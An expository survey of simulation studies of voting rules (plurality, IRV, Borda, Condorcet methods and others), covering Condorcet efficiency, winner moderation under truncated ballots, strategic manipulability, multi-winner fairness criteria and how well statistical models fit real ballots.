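Merrill later used simulated elections to fit a logistic regression that predicts each rule's Condorcet efficiency from the number of candidates, the number of issues, the correlation between issues and the relative dispersion. He then compared its predictions with simulations that changed other features of the Euclidean model. For many rules, efficiency was low in a polarised society and rose when voters were unsure where the candidates stood. Approval voting and Coombs were the least sensitive to these changes.

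Polarisation can leave a centrist candidate with few first places even when the candidates do not move. In the earlier version of the example with two groups of voters, B is still the Condorcet winner but has under 4% of first places. Surprisingly, voter uncertainty can help IRV and plurality when candidates are closely spaced. Independent errors by each voter move the profile towards impartial culture, under which both rules elect the Condorcet winner more often than they do with closely spaced candidates.

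### Which comparisons hold in every setting

Chamberlin and Cohen's eight settings and Merrill's nine give these ranges of Condorcet efficiency:

| Rule | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 21% | 81% |
| IRV | 32% | 97% |
| Borda | 83% | 97% |
| Coombs | 81% | 99% |

Plurality has the lowest efficiency of these four rules in all 17 settings. Coombs beats Borda in every setting except Chamberlin and Cohen's low-dispersion setting with 1,000 voters. IRV beats Borda in only four settings, which are the three with impartial-culture rankings and Merrill's setting with four uncorrelated issues and a dispersion of 1. Borda has the highest or joint-highest social-utility efficiency of Merrill's rules in every setting, and plurality always has the lowest.

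IRV can eliminate the Condorcet winner even when the head-to-head votes are not close, because a central candidate can win all of them comfortably and still have the fewest first places. An older argument that the choice of culture should not affect how the rules rank therefore fails for IRV. Peter Fishburn and William Gehrlein had worried that their random profiles produced too many close elections and so understated the rules' efficiency. Hayes replied that adding elections that were less close would not change the order of the rules, because every rule would elect the same winner in them. This is largely true for plurality, approval voting and Borda, the rules in her simulations.

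The percentages are much less certain than the order of the rules. According to a report cited by Accurate Democracy, Tideman simulated rankings from survey data and found that plurality elected the Condorcet winner in 95% of three-candidate elections. The figure was 79% in the random society and 56% in the Euclidean model with two correlated issues and a dispersion of 0.5.

Chamberlin and Cohen's simulations, like Merrill's, also assume complete, sincere ballots. The 2026 study of candidate moderation shows that truncated ballots can narrow the gap between IRV and Condorcet methods. Hayes simulated small, well-informed electorates in which voters chose their ballots strategically. Plurality came first on one of her two efficiency measures, Borda second and approval voting last.

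## Whether Condorcet methods elect more moderate winners than instant-runoff voting

A Condorcet method is any voting rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. In one set of four-candidate simulations using one-dimensional Euclidean models, which place voters and candidates on a left-right line, winners under instant-runoff voting (IRV) were on average 41% further from the median voter than winners under a Condorcet method. With the same electorates and the same way of choosing candidates, the difference fell to 3% when voters left distant candidates off their ballots.

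### American states on a line

In *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024) asked whether IRV could reduce political polarisation in the United States. They built an electorate for each state from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 people. They placed voters on a line from −0.5 on the left to 0.5 on the right, divided into five equal sections. Strong Democrats go in the leftmost section, other Democrats and people who lean Democratic in the next, and people who identify with neither party in the middle. Republicans fill the two sections on the right in the same way. Each state has 100,000 simulated voters. The survey answers set the probability that a voter falls in each section, and the voter's position within the section is random.

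For each election, the program picks four of these voters as candidates, because Alaska's IRV elections have up to four. Every voter ranks all four. Atkinson and his co-authors simulated 100,000 elections per state and compared the positions of the IRV and Condorcet winners.

They concluded that IRV elects candidates further from the median voter than other ranked methods do, especially in the most polarised states. In an Election Law Blog post summarising an earlier draft, Foley adds that Condorcet winners were closer to the median on average in every state.

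When voters and candidates lie on a line and every voter ranks all the candidates, the median voter theorem guarantees that no rule can elect a candidate closer to the median than a Condorcet method does. The direction of this result is therefore certain without the simulation, which estimates the size of the gap.

To analyse why polarisation matters, Atkinson and Ganz (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization*, simulated elections with one candidate at the median and one opponent drawn from the voters on each side. The median candidate wins under IRV if they reach the final round, so the result depends on first-choice votes. When voters are spread uniformly between −1 and 1, the median candidate gets 25% of these votes on average. Moving half of the voters between −0.5 and 0.5 to the outer parts of the line reduces this to about 16%.

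However, the median candidate can gain if only voters who are already far from the centre move further out. When an example from the same paper is applied to both sides, the median candidate's average share rises to about 27%. The opponents are drawn from the same voters, so they also become more extreme and leave more of the line to the median candidate. Polarisation therefore hurts a centrist under IRV mainly when voters leave the middle.

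Neither team disputes that IRV elects more moderate winners than plurality on average. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023), in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*, compare the two methods with voters and candidates placed on a line. They look for exclusion zones, which are intervals where the presence of any candidate prevents candidates outside the interval from winning.

### Voters who skip candidates, stay at home or make mistakes

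In *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026), David McCune and seven co-authors tested Atkinson and colleagues' conclusion. They used the same survey but a different question, which asks people to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. They argue that party loyalty is a poor measure of ideology, since someone on the far left may not feel like a strong Democrat, and someone who rejects both parties may be a right-wing libertarian.

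Each answer corresponds to a section of the line about 0.14 wide. Few people call themselves "somewhat" liberal or conservative, so the distribution of voters in most states has three peaks, at liberal, middle of the road and conservative. McCune and colleagues also made a two-peaked version of each electorate by moving middle-of-the-road respondents who favoured a party towards that party's side.

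For each state and electorate, they simulated 100,000 elections with three candidates and 100,000 with four, under each of six models. The idealised model keeps the complete, accurate ballots of the earlier study. The others change the voters' behaviour:

- In the model with truncation by distance, voters leave out candidates who are too far away. The cutoff is 0.37 with three candidates and 0.26 with four. The researchers chose these values to produce a realistic share of bullet votes, which are ballots that rank only one candidate. In real American ranked-choice elections without a strong majority candidate, the median share is about 35%.
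- With random truncation, each voter casts a bullet vote with probability 35% in three-candidate elections and 34% in four-candidate ones. With four candidates, another 20% of voters rank only two. These rates also come from real elections.
- With abstention, people vote only if a candidate is within 0.14 of them. This gives a turnout of roughly 60% to 70% with three candidates, similar to the 2024 presidential election.
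- With errors about positions, each voter sees each candidate up to 0.14 to the left or right of the true position. The errors are random and separate for each voter.
- The combined model includes truncation by distance, abstention and errors.

The size of the errors is the only setting without an empirical basis. McCune and his co-authors set it by reasoning that a voter might mistake a somewhat conservative candidate for a centrist, but not for a liberal. Errors of this size changed about 35% of ballots with three candidates and 55% with four. The researchers call the combined model "most realistic" but say they do not know whether it is.

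*Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* also adds bullet votes to some of its one- and two-dimensional Euclidean models. Most earlier simulations assumed complete rankings.

### How far the gap shrinks

The next table shows the winner's average distance from the median voter in four-candidate elections with two-peaked electorates. Each figure averages 5.1 million elections across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, so sampling error is negligible.

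| Voters' behaviour | IRV | Condorcet | Difference | IRV distance relative to Condorcet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised | 0.142 | 0.101 | 0.041 | 41% greater |
| Errors about positions | 0.141 | 0.101 | 0.040 | 40% greater |
| Abstention | 0.182 | 0.140 | 0.042 | 30% greater |
| Random truncation | 0.152 | 0.129 | 0.023 | 18% greater |
| Truncation by distance | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.004 | 3% greater |
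| Combined | 0.183 | 0.173 | 0.010 | 6% greater |

Truncation by distance closes the gap by making Condorcet winners less moderate. The average Condorcet winner moves from 0.101 to 0.144, while the IRV winner hardly moves.

The percentages overstate how much abstention matters to this comparison. Abstention moves both winners away from the median by about the same amount, so the absolute difference between their distances from the median stays at about 0.04. Even in the idealised model, the difference is less than a third of one step on the seven-point ideology scale.

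In Alaska, the idealised distances are 0.132 for IRV and 0.097 for Condorcet, a gap of 36%. The gap is 34% with errors, 27% with abstention, 15% with random truncation and 9% with truncation by distance. In the combined model it is still 23%, much more than the national average of 6%. In Michigan, the idealised distances are 0.189 and 0.134, a gap of 41%, which falls to zero with truncation by distance and to 8% in the combined model. A passage in the paper puts Michigan's idealised gap at 32%, which does not match these distances. Vermont's idealised gap is only 14%, and it disappears in the combined model.

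The other settings have smaller gaps to begin with. This table shows how much further the average IRV winner is from the median than the average Condorcet winner:

| Voters' behaviour | Two peaks, three candidates | Three peaks, four candidates | Three peaks, three candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised | 16% | 30% | 11% |
| Errors about positions | 15% | 29% | 11% |
| Abstention | 13% | 14% | 5% |
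| Random truncation | 10% | 17% | 8% |
| Truncation by distance | 10% | 6% | 10% |
| Combined | 10% | 8% | 3% |

A fourth candidate widens the idealised gap between the methods because it gives a Condorcet method another chance to elect someone near the median. In two-peaked electorates, the average distance between the Condorcet winner and the median falls from 0.124 to 0.101, while the IRV winner's average distance falls only from 0.144 to 0.142.

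Truncation by distance has by far the largest effect with four candidates, but not with three, probably because the cutoffs differ. The "liberal" section of the line runs from about −0.36 to −0.21. With three candidates, the cutoff is 0.37, so everyone in that section can rank a candidate at 0. With four, the cutoff is 0.26, so about two thirds of them leave that candidate out unless it is their favourite. A centrist therefore loses support from one of the electorate's main groups. The claim that the gap largely disappears is strongest for the four-candidate elections that Atkinson and colleagues studied.

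### Why it matters who leaves candidates out

A centrist with few first places wins head-to-head votes through the second choices of voters on the far side. For example, suppose that 100 voters rank three candidates, with B in the centre:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 42 | ABC |
| 9 | BAC |
| 9 | BCA |
| 40 | CBA |

B is the Condorcet winner because it beats A by 58 votes to 42 and C by 60 to 40. IRV eliminates B, and A then beats C by 51 to 49.

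Suppose a random 35% of each group cast bullet votes. Of C's 40 supporters, 26 still rank B above A, so B beats A by 44 to 42. B also beats C and remains the Condorcet winner.

If the same number of bullet votes come only from the outer groups, 18 from A's supporters and 17 from C's, A beats B by 42 to 41 because only 23 of C's supporters still rank B. A also beats C, so A is now both the Condorcet winner and the IRV winner. Truncation by distance has this effect because the voters furthest from the centre are the most likely to leave the centrist off their ballots.

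The same mechanism appeared on real ballots in Alaska's 2022 special election, where IRV eliminated the Condorcet winner, Nick Begich. Foley and Maskin (2025) report in *Condorcet Voting* that 18% of ballots ranked Sarah Palin first and Begich second, while 11% ranked only Palin. The ballots that ranked Begich second counted for him against Mary Peltola, but the Palin-only ballots counted for neither.

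Begich remained the Condorcet winner even though about 30% of all ballots were bullet votes, which name a single candidate. But his lead over Peltola was small. McCune and his co-authors calculate that about 8,500 more bullet votes from Palin's supporters would have made Peltola the Condorcet winner. Palin encouraged bullet votes, but only 36% of her supporters cast them.

Errors about positions matter least because they mostly cancel out. When two candidates are far apart, an error can change a voter's order only if the voter is near their midpoint, and voters on both sides of it make mistakes. When two candidates are close together, errors can affect voters anywhere on the line, but the winner's position is about the same whichever of the two wins. Errors cancel less completely in lopsided electorates, where one side of a midpoint may have many more voters than the other. McCune and his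 co-authors found that, in four-candidate elections with two-peaked electorates, errors narrowed the gap mainly where the electorate was lopsided, above all in the District of Columbia.

### Similar averages can hide different winners

Two rules can elect different candidates even when their winners are, on average, equally far from the median. In the combined model for Michigan, with three peaks and four candidates, the winner's average distance from the median was 0.116 under IRV and 0.122 under Condorcet, but the two rules chose different winners in about 35% of elections. IRV more often elected somewhat liberal and middle-of-the-road candidates, and the Condorcet method more often elected somewhat conservative ones.

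IRV and Condorcet methods disagree much more often in these simulations than in real elections. *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, a study by McCune's team for the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy, examined about 4,000 real elections and found that IRV and Condorcet methods nearly always chose the same winner. Hill (2025), who defends IRV, makes a similar objection to the original study in *Shaky political “science” misses mark on ranked choice voting*. Hill notes that IRV elected the Condorcet winner in only 60% of the study's simulated elections, compared with 99% of real ones. Part of the difference comes from real elections in which one candidate has a majority of first places and so wins under both rules. Candidates drawn at random from the electorate may also poorly represent the people who actually run.

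Truncated ballots also allow other rules, such as Bucklin and Borda, to elect more moderate winners than a Condorcet method, which cannot happen in the idealised model. Bucklin counts first places, then adds second places and so on until at least one candidate reaches a majority, and elects the candidate with the highest total. In the combined model with two peaks and four candidates, the average distance is 0.163 for Bucklin, 0.166 for Borda and 0.173 for Condorcet. Counting the District of Columbia as a state, Bucklin has the smallest distance in 29 states, Borda in 21, IRV in one (Vermont) and the Condorcet method in none.

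### What Atkinson and colleagues could answer

Atkinson and colleagues could object to the distance cutoff. Random truncation produces a similar share of bullet votes but preserves more than half of the original difference, and McCune and his co-authors know of no thorough study of why voters cast short ballots. They also give an example in which their cutoff may be unrealistic. A voter at −0.5 who faces candidates at −0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 would cast a bullet vote under the cutoff, but a real voter might rank the candidate at 0.2 second to help defeat the one at 0.4. They accept that another realistic model could restore a large difference, and that real preferences may not fit on a line.

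Voters might also rank more candidates if a Condorcet method decided the election. McCune and his co-authors doubt this, because voters already cast many short ballots under IRV without much incentive to do so. They suggest that a Condorcet method could produce more bullet votes, since candidates like Palin and Peltola would have a reason to ask for them.

The most important possible answer is that both studies draw candidates at random, so neither captures how a voting rule affects who runs and what positions they take. Atkinson and Ganz argue in *Robust Electoral Competition* that if the major parties neglect the centre, a Condorcet method allows a moderate third candidate to enter and win. This could make winners more moderate than the simulations suggest. But truncated ballots would also weaken this incentive, because centrists would win less often. McCune and his co-authors do not present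 their results as a case against Condorcet methods, and would like a jurisdiction to adopt one so that researchers can observe how voters and candidates respond.

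## How often rules are open to strategic voting or break fairness criteria

In three-candidate elections based on a German opinion survey, some group of voters could gain by misreporting their preferences in 2% of cases under instant-runoff voting (IRV) and 38% under the Borda rule. Under impartial culture (IC) with 99 voters, both rates are much higher, at 16% for IRV and 99% for Borda.

### When a profile is manipulable

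A profile is manipulable under a voting rule if voters who prefer some other candidate to the winner can elect that candidate by changing their ballots, while everyone else votes sincerely. The following example comes from Green-Armytage's *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (2013):

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 49 | ABC |
| 24 | BAC |
| 24 | BCA |
| 3 | CBA |

Plurality elects A, who has 49 first places to B's 48. If the three CBA voters vote for B instead, B wins, and they prefer B to A. Green-Armytage calls this strategy "compromising".

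Borda elects B by 148 points to A's 122. The 49 ABC voters can make A win by reporting ACB, which takes 49 points from B. This strategy, called burying, also works against MaxiMin, which compares the candidates' worst head-to-head results. MaxiMin elects B if everyone is sincere. If the 49 voters bury B, C beats B by 52 to 48, A beats C by 73 to 27, and B still beats A by 51 to 49. A wins because its only defeat is the narrowest of the three.

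IRV removes C and elects B by 51 to 49, and no group of voters can get a result it prefers by voting strategically. A's supporters would have to get B eliminated before the final round, but B has 48% of first places and so can't come last of three. With three candidates, IRV is safe from strategic voting whenever the Condorcet winner has more than a third of the first places.

Programs can't try every possible set of false ballots, so researchers write a separate test for each rule. For plurality, the program gives a rival the votes of everyone who prefers that rival to the winner and recounts. For IRV, it checks whether the rival's supporters could bring about each order of elimination that ends with the rival winning.

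These tests show whether a coalition could succeed, but not whether voters would have the information and discipline to try. But many strategies are simple. Green-Armytage found that the coalition can succeed in about 95% of manipulable cases by putting its candidate first and the sincere winner last, though the share is only about two thirds for IRV.

### Fifty-four rules and six sources of voters

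Green-Armytage and colleagues tested 54 rules on three-candidate elections. Many of the rules are variations on a few designs. Eleven of them, for example, give one point for a first place, none for a last place and between 0 and 1 for a second place, which covers plurality (0) and Borda (0.5). The voters came from six sources:

- The Politbarometer is a regular survey that asks German voters to rate politicians. Every set of three politicians in one survey makes an election, and 610 surveys from 1977 to 2008 give 126,637 elections.
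- The American National Election Studies (ANES) ask Americans to rate politicians from 0 to 100. Ten presidential election years give 847 elections.
- IC and impartial anonymous culture (IAC) both use normally distributed utilities. Under IAC, the program assigns three draws to the candidates in the order of the voter's ranking.
- Two Euclidean models, with one and eight dimensions, draw voters and candidates from the same normal distribution. A voter's utility for a candidate falls by one for each unit of distance.

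In the surveys, the ratings serve as utilities, and only respondents who rated all three politicians count as voters. A respondent who rated two politicians equally counts as half a ballot for each order of the two. Each of the four artificial models generates 30,000 elections of 99 voters.

The study also measured efficiency, the share of elections in which a rule elects the candidate with the highest total utility when everyone votes sincerely. Unlike Merrill's social-utility efficiency, this measure gives no partial credit for electing a candidate who is nearly as good.

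### IRV resists strategy best under most sources

The table shows the share of three-candidate elections that are manipulable. The 54-rule study gives exact rates only for the Politbarometer. The other columns come from Green-Armytage's earlier study, which used equivalent Euclidean and IC models with 99 voters and a slightly different selection of ANES data.

| Rule | Politbarometer | ANES | Eight dimensions | One dimension | IC |
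|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 2% | 3% | 2% | 17% | 16% |
| MaxiMin | 15% | 28% | 20% | 15% | 95% |
| Plurality | 23% | 29% | 21% | 28% | 95% |
| Approval | 28% | 58% | 45% | 55% | 99% |
| Coombs | 34% | 66% | 42% | 19% | 100% |
| Borda | 38% | 55% | 43% | 51% | 99% |

IRV also resists strategy best under IAC, for which Green-Armytage and colleagues give a graph instead of exact rates.

The IRV row also applies to Condorcet-IRV, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the IRV winner otherwise. Green-Armytage and colleagues proved that with three candidates, the two rules are manipulable in exactly the same elections under any culture.

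They also proved a more general result for any number of candidates. If a majority of voters can always elect whomever they want under a rule by coordinating, adding a Condorcet check to that rule never makes a safe election manipulable. In an election that is safe under the original rule, no majority prefers another candidate to the winner, A, so no other candidate can be the Condorcet winner. Voters who prefer another candidate, B, to A already rank B above A, so they can't make B the Condorcet winner by changing their ballots. In the Politbarometer elections, adding the check to Borda, which gives Black's rule, lowers manipulability from 38% to 23%.

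The rules differ much less in efficiency. With the Politbarometer data, plurality elects the candidate with the highest total utility in 90% of elections, IRV in 94%, and Condorcet-IRV and Borda in 95%. Borda is 0.3 percentage points more efficient than Condorcet-IRV, but its manipulability is 36 points higher. Range voting, which adds up the voters' ratings, is perfectly efficient by construction if voters are sincere, but it is manipulable in 82% of elections. Picking one ballot at random and electing its first choice is never manipulable, but its efficiency is 52%.

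### A stable order is not a stable frequency

Green-Armytage and colleagues describe their results as "highly robust" across the six sources. The table supports this for several comparisons between rules. IRV has the lowest rate in four of the five columns, and Borda is more manipulable than plurality and MaxiMin in all five. The frequencies themselves vary widely, from 15% to 95% for MaxiMin and from 38% to 99% for Borda.

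Their main evidence for robustness is the correlation between the rules' scores under different sources. The scores for resistance to strategy correlate at 0.99 between the two surveys, and IAC's scores correlate at 0.97 to 0.99 with those from the surveys and the eight-dimensional model. But correlations do not detect a general change in level, since the correlation would still be 1 if one source doubled every rule's manipulability. Approval voting, for instance, is manipulable twice as often in the ANES column as in the Politbarometer column.

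Even the order of the rules is less stable under the other two sources, the one-dimensional model and impartial culture, which the study calls outliers. The one-dimensional model's correlations with the surveys, the eight-dimensional model and IAC are only 0.76 to 0.83, and impartial culture's are 0.57 to 0.62. In the one-dimensional model, MaxiMin is slightly less manipulable than IRV, and the gap is too large to be sampling error. Coombs, one of the most manipulable rules elsewhere, is less manipulable than plurality in this model.

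Impartial culture (IC) is an outlier because it produces near-ties, which leave most rules open to strategic voting in close to 100% of elections, so their rates can hardly differ. If three candidates are almost tied, the plurality winner has about a third of the first-place votes, but about half of the voters prefer any given rival to the winner and could elect that rival by all voting for them. The effect is weaker in small electorates. With nine voters under IC, Green-Armytage finds that plurality is open to strategic voting in 39% of elections, Borda in 59% and Coombs in 62%.

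Manipulability also depends on the number of candidates. In the ANES elections, IRV's manipulability rate rises from 3% with three candidates to 22% with six, while Borda's rises from 55% to 92%. IRV remains less manipulable than Borda, but calling it "almost never manipulable" would be accurate only for elections with few candidates.

### Fairness criteria in elections with several winners

Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, asked how often rules that elect a committee violate criteria that voting theorists consider desirable. They simulated elections with 50 voters, five to seven candidates and every committee size from one seat to one fewer than the number of candidates. For each setting they drew 25,000 profiles from each of 16 distributions, which they sorted by how much structure the votes have:

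- IC and IAC have little structure.
- The Mallows model, the urn model and eight Euclidean models have a moderate amount.
- The most structured distributions are unanimous profiles, single-peaked profiles by Conitzer's and Walsh's methods, and stratified profiles, in which all voters rank one half of the candidates above the other half but order each half at random.

They checked 13 criteria, including these three:

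- If every member of some committee would beat every non-member head-to-head, the rule must elect that committee. This extends the idea of a Condorcet winner.
- Dummett's condition protects large groups with the same favourites. If two fifths of the voters put the same two candidates in their top two places, and there are five seats, both candidates must win.
- Local stability is violated if a group large enough to deserve one seat agrees on an outsider whom they all prefer to every elected member. With 50 voters and five seats, ten voters are enough.

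The next table gives the violation rates for seven candidates, averaged over the distributions and committee sizes. Borda elects the candidates with the most Borda points, and the single non-transferable vote (SNTV) elects those with the most first places. Under Bloc, voters approve as many candidates as there are seats, and the candidates with the most approvals win. The single transferable vote (STV), the multi-winner form of IRV, elects candidates who reach a quota and transfers their surplus votes. Chamberlin-Courant maximises the number of voters who approve at least one winner.

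| Rule | Average of 13 criteria | Condorcet committee | Dummett's condition | Local stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 2.1% | 12.5% | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Bloc | 3.9% | 25.4% | 8.0% | 10.6% |
| STV | 4.8% | 44.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| SNTV | 9.9% | 61.9% | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| Chamberlin-Courant | 19.5% | 75.6% | 30.8% | 30.1% |
| Random committee | 23.7% | 84.5% | 32.6% | 41.9% |

Borda has the lowest average violation rate of the existing rules, but this depends on which criteria are included. The Condorcet criterion accounts for about 70% of STV's violations. Without that criterion, the averages are 1.3% for Borda and 1.6% for STV. STV is clearly better for anyone who cares mainly about minorities, since it never violates Dummett's condition.

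Caiata and colleagues found that most rules violate more criteria in highly structured profiles. Under IC and IAC, even the worst possible committee violates relatively few. Many criteria apply only when voters agree on something. For example, a rule can't fail to represent a large united group if no such group exists. A low violation rate under IC may therefore be weak evidence of how good the rule is. Rates of strategic voting, by contrast, are highest under IC.

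Two distributions with similar amounts of structure can also give different results. Many rules often violate local stability in Conitzer's single-peaked profiles but not in Walsh's, probably because Conitzer's method puts more voters near the ends of the line, and a committee may include no one these voters like.

Some violations come from tie-breaking. When all voters have the same ranking, SNTV gives every vote to one candidate, so the tie-breaking order fills the other seats. Chamberlin-Courant has a similar problem, because many committees can tie by containing a candidate whom every voter approves. A version that breaks these ties in favour of committees with more approved members violates 6.1% of the criteria on average, compared with 19.5% for the version without this tie-breaking rule.

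Caiata and colleagues also tested the rules on a small set of real rankings from PrefLib, an online library of preference data. With five candidates, Borda still had a lower average than STV (1.5% against 1.9%). STV had the lower average with six candidates (1.9% against 2.3%) and seven (2.7% against 3.0%). There were only 15 to 22 profiles for each number of candidates, so these small gaps do not show that STV is better, but they cast doubt on Borda's lead.

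Neural networks trained on simulated profiles to choose committees that violate as few criteria as possible did much worse on the real rankings. With seven candidates, their violation rate averaged 1.7% on simulated profiles, lower than Borda's. On the real rankings, networks trained on a mixture of all the distributions averaged 10.2%, more than three times Borda's rate.

### Why the order can survive a change of model

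The order of rules by manipulability is fairly stable because much of it depends on one quantity, the strength of the leading candidate. In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) calculated how strong the leader has to be for a rule to resist such manipulation under Perturbed Culture, where each voter has the same fixed ranking with probability θ and a random one otherwise.

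Take plurality with three candidates and a large electorate. The leader gets θ + (1 − θ)/3 of the first places, and (1 − θ)/2 of the voters prefer a given rival. These voters can elect the rival if their share is larger than the leader's, which is true when θ is below 1/7. Plurality is therefore almost always manipulable below this threshold and almost never above it. For three candidates, the thresholds are:

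| Rule | Threshold for θ |
|---|---|
| IRV | 0 |
| MaxiMin, plurality | 1/7 |
| Borda, Coombs | 1/4 |

IRV's threshold is zero because, in a large electorate, even a slight advantage gives the leading candidate more than a third of first-place votes and a majority against each rival. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* extends this argument to any number of candidates.

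An election whose leader is strong enough to make Borda safe from manipulation is also safe under MaxiMin, plurality and IRV. A source with weaker leaders produces more manipulable elections but doesn't change the order of the thresholds. Rules with the same threshold also have similar manipulation rates in the eight-dimensional model: 20% for MaxiMin and 21% for plurality, and 42% for Coombs and 43% for Borda. Impartial culture corresponds to θ = 0, which is below every threshold except IRV's.

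Durand compared these predictions with film ratings from Netflix and with ballots from political elections collected by FairVote, an American group that promotes ranked voting. Manipulation was possible much less often in the political elections, but the order of the rules was nearly the same in both collections. With five candidates, this order closely matched the order of the thresholds, except for Coombs and Bucklin.

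The ranking of Borda and IRV by Condorcet efficiency reversed between models, but it does not depend on a single such quantity. Under Perturbed Culture, both rules elect the leader of a large electorate for any θ above zero. The reversal comes from Euclidean elections in which close rivals take first-place votes from the Condorcet winner, which hurts IRV much more than Borda.

The same squeeze can also make IRV manipulable. Whenever IRV fails to elect the Condorcet winner, a majority prefers that candidate to the actual winner and could elect the candidate by ranking them first. In the elsim simulations with three candidates, two correlated issues and a relative dispersion of 0.5, IRV missed 28% of Condorcet winners, so at least 28% of those elections were manipulable. The Euclidean models behind the table all have a relative dispersion of 1. With closely spaced candidates, IRV might still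 be manipulable less often than Borda, which is also open to burying, but it could easily be manipulable more often than MaxiMin, as it already is in one dimension.

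## How closely the models match real ballots

Researchers can use rankings that people have actually given to test what each model implies about near-ties, closely spaced candidates and large majorities in real elections. For three candidates, a spatial model with fitted parameters describes these rankings far better than impartial culture (IC) or impartial anonymous culture (IAC). With more candidates, no model has comparable support.

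### Three ways to test a culture

The most direct test compares the shares of the six possible rankings of three candidates. Under IC, each share should be close to 1/6 in a large election. Researchers measure an election's distance from equal shares by squaring the six differences from 1/6, adding them and taking the square root. For an IC election with 600 voters, chance alone produces a distance of about 0.04. A large Mallows electorate with φ = 0.5 has a distance of 0.27.

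A single large election can refute IC but not IAC, because IAC makes every combination of shares equally likely. Testing IAC requires checking across many elections whether some combinations are more common than others.

Another test uses the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed votes under a model. Suppose that the rankings ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA get 40, 20, 15, 10, 10 and 5 votes. The log-likelihood is each count times the logarithm of that ranking's probability, added up over the six rankings. It is −179 under IC and −159 under a Mallows model with central ranking ABC and φ = 0.5, so these votes are more than 600 million times as probable under the Mallows model. A model with more adjustable parameters can fit better merely because it is more flexible, so researchers often add a penalty for each parameter. One such score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),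 where lower is better:

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + number of parameters × ln(number of votes)

Researchers can also compare how often a paradox occurs in simulated and real elections. This test is weaker, because very different models can give the same frequency. For example, large Mallows electorates and one-dimensional Euclidean ones both have almost no majority cycles, but their rankings are distributed differently.

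### A spatial model fitted to three-candidate elections

In *Modeling the Outcomes of Vote-Casting in Actual Elections*, Tideman and Plassmann (2012) compared twelve statistical models of voting with two collections of three-candidate rankings, one from elections and one from surveys. A two-dimensional spatial model fitted both collections far better than any other model from earlier simulation studies.

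*How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?* (Plassmann and Tideman, 2013) describes a model in which voters' positions follow a circular normal distribution in a plane and the three candidates form a triangle. The perpendicular bisectors of the triangle's sides meet at a point and divide the plane into six sectors, one for each ranking of the candidates. The probability of a ranking is the share of the voter distribution in its sector.

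If T is at the centre of the electorate, every ranking is as common as its reverse, and all head-to-head votes are tied in expectation. If the six sectors also have equal angles, the model is IC. The distance between T and the centre therefore controls how far elections are from a three-way tie. Plassmann and Tideman draw this distance from a Weibull distribution whose parameters they took from real voting data. The average distance is about 0.6 of the voters' standard deviation. At that distance, one candidate can beat another by up to about 73% to 27%.

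The model can't reproduce every possible election because it has only four free quantities, while six shares that add up to 1 have five. It also can't be used to work out how far apart the candidates are, because moving all three the same distance towards or away from T leaves the bisectors, and so the rankings, unchanged.

Real ballots vary more than they would if voters were independent, so Plassmann and Tideman let the probabilities themselves vary randomly around the values given by the geometry. The shares then vary as much as in a sample of 331 independent voters, however large the electorate. Close elections therefore remain possible among a million voters, whereas they practically disappear in a Mallows model with φ fixed below 1.

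Plassmann and Tideman use the model only because it generates rankings with nearly the same distribution as real ones. They do not defend it as an account of how voters think; Henry and Mourifié had tested it as one and rejected it.

### Paradox rates under the fitted model

The next table shows how often a rule fails to elect the Condorcet winner in three-candidate elections. The IC figures come from Merrill and the IAC figures from Gehrlein and Lepelley.

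| Rule | Fitted model, 21 voters | IC, 25 voters | Fitted model, 1,000,000 voters | IAC, many voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coombs | 0.8% | 3.7% | – | – |
| Borda | 5.6% | 9.2% | 2.6% | 8.9% |
| Plurality | 9.2% | 20.9% | 4.5% | 11.9% |
| Anti-plurality | – | – | 13.7% | 37.0% |

Anti-plurality elects the candidate with the fewest last places. Ordering the rules by failure rate gives the same result under all the models, but the rates under IC and IAC are 1.6 to 4.6 times those under the fitted model. This supports the view that these two cultures exaggerate such failures.

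The fitted spatial model's match to real ballots does not support every Euclidean model. In the elsim simulations with three closely spaced candidates and two correlated issues, plurality failed to elect the Condorcet winner in 44% of the elections that had one, about ten times the rate in the fitted model for large electorates. Researchers who cite the spatial model's success should therefore also use its fitted parameters.

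Plassmann and Tideman expect their rates to be very close to those in actual elections, but Hal Stern's 1993 results suggest that fitting a model to different data can easily change a rate by a factor of two. Stern calibrated another model to the 1980 presidential election of the American Psychological Association. With 201 voters, plurality missed the Condorcet winner in 13.4% of his simulated elections, compared with 6.4% in the fitted spatial model with 101 voters. Coombs missed the Condorcet winner in 0.006% of Stern's elections, compared with 0.5% in the spatial model.

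In a comparison of 14 rules, Black's rule and Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes every candidate whose Borda score is at or below the average, were the best at avoiding most paradoxes. In *Which voting rule is most likely to choose the “best” candidate?*, Tideman and Plassmann (2014) used a fitted spatial model to simulate elections in which they could define one candidate as the best. Black's rule tended to choose that candidate most often, while Bucklin, plurality and anti-plurality tended to do so least often.

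These results cover only three candidates. With four, calculating the probabilities requires integrating a three-dimensional normal distribution over wedges, and Plassmann and Tideman had no algorithm for this. They could simulate four-candidate elections but couldn't find the parameters that match real ones.

### Film ratings as ballots

Netflix released about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films for a public competition. Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith turned these ratings into elections in *An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets*. They took three films at a time and counted the users who had rated all three differently, because ratings of 5, 3 and 1, for example, give a complete ranking. They kept only the sets with at least 350 such users, the cutoff that Tideman and Plassmann had used to limit random noise.

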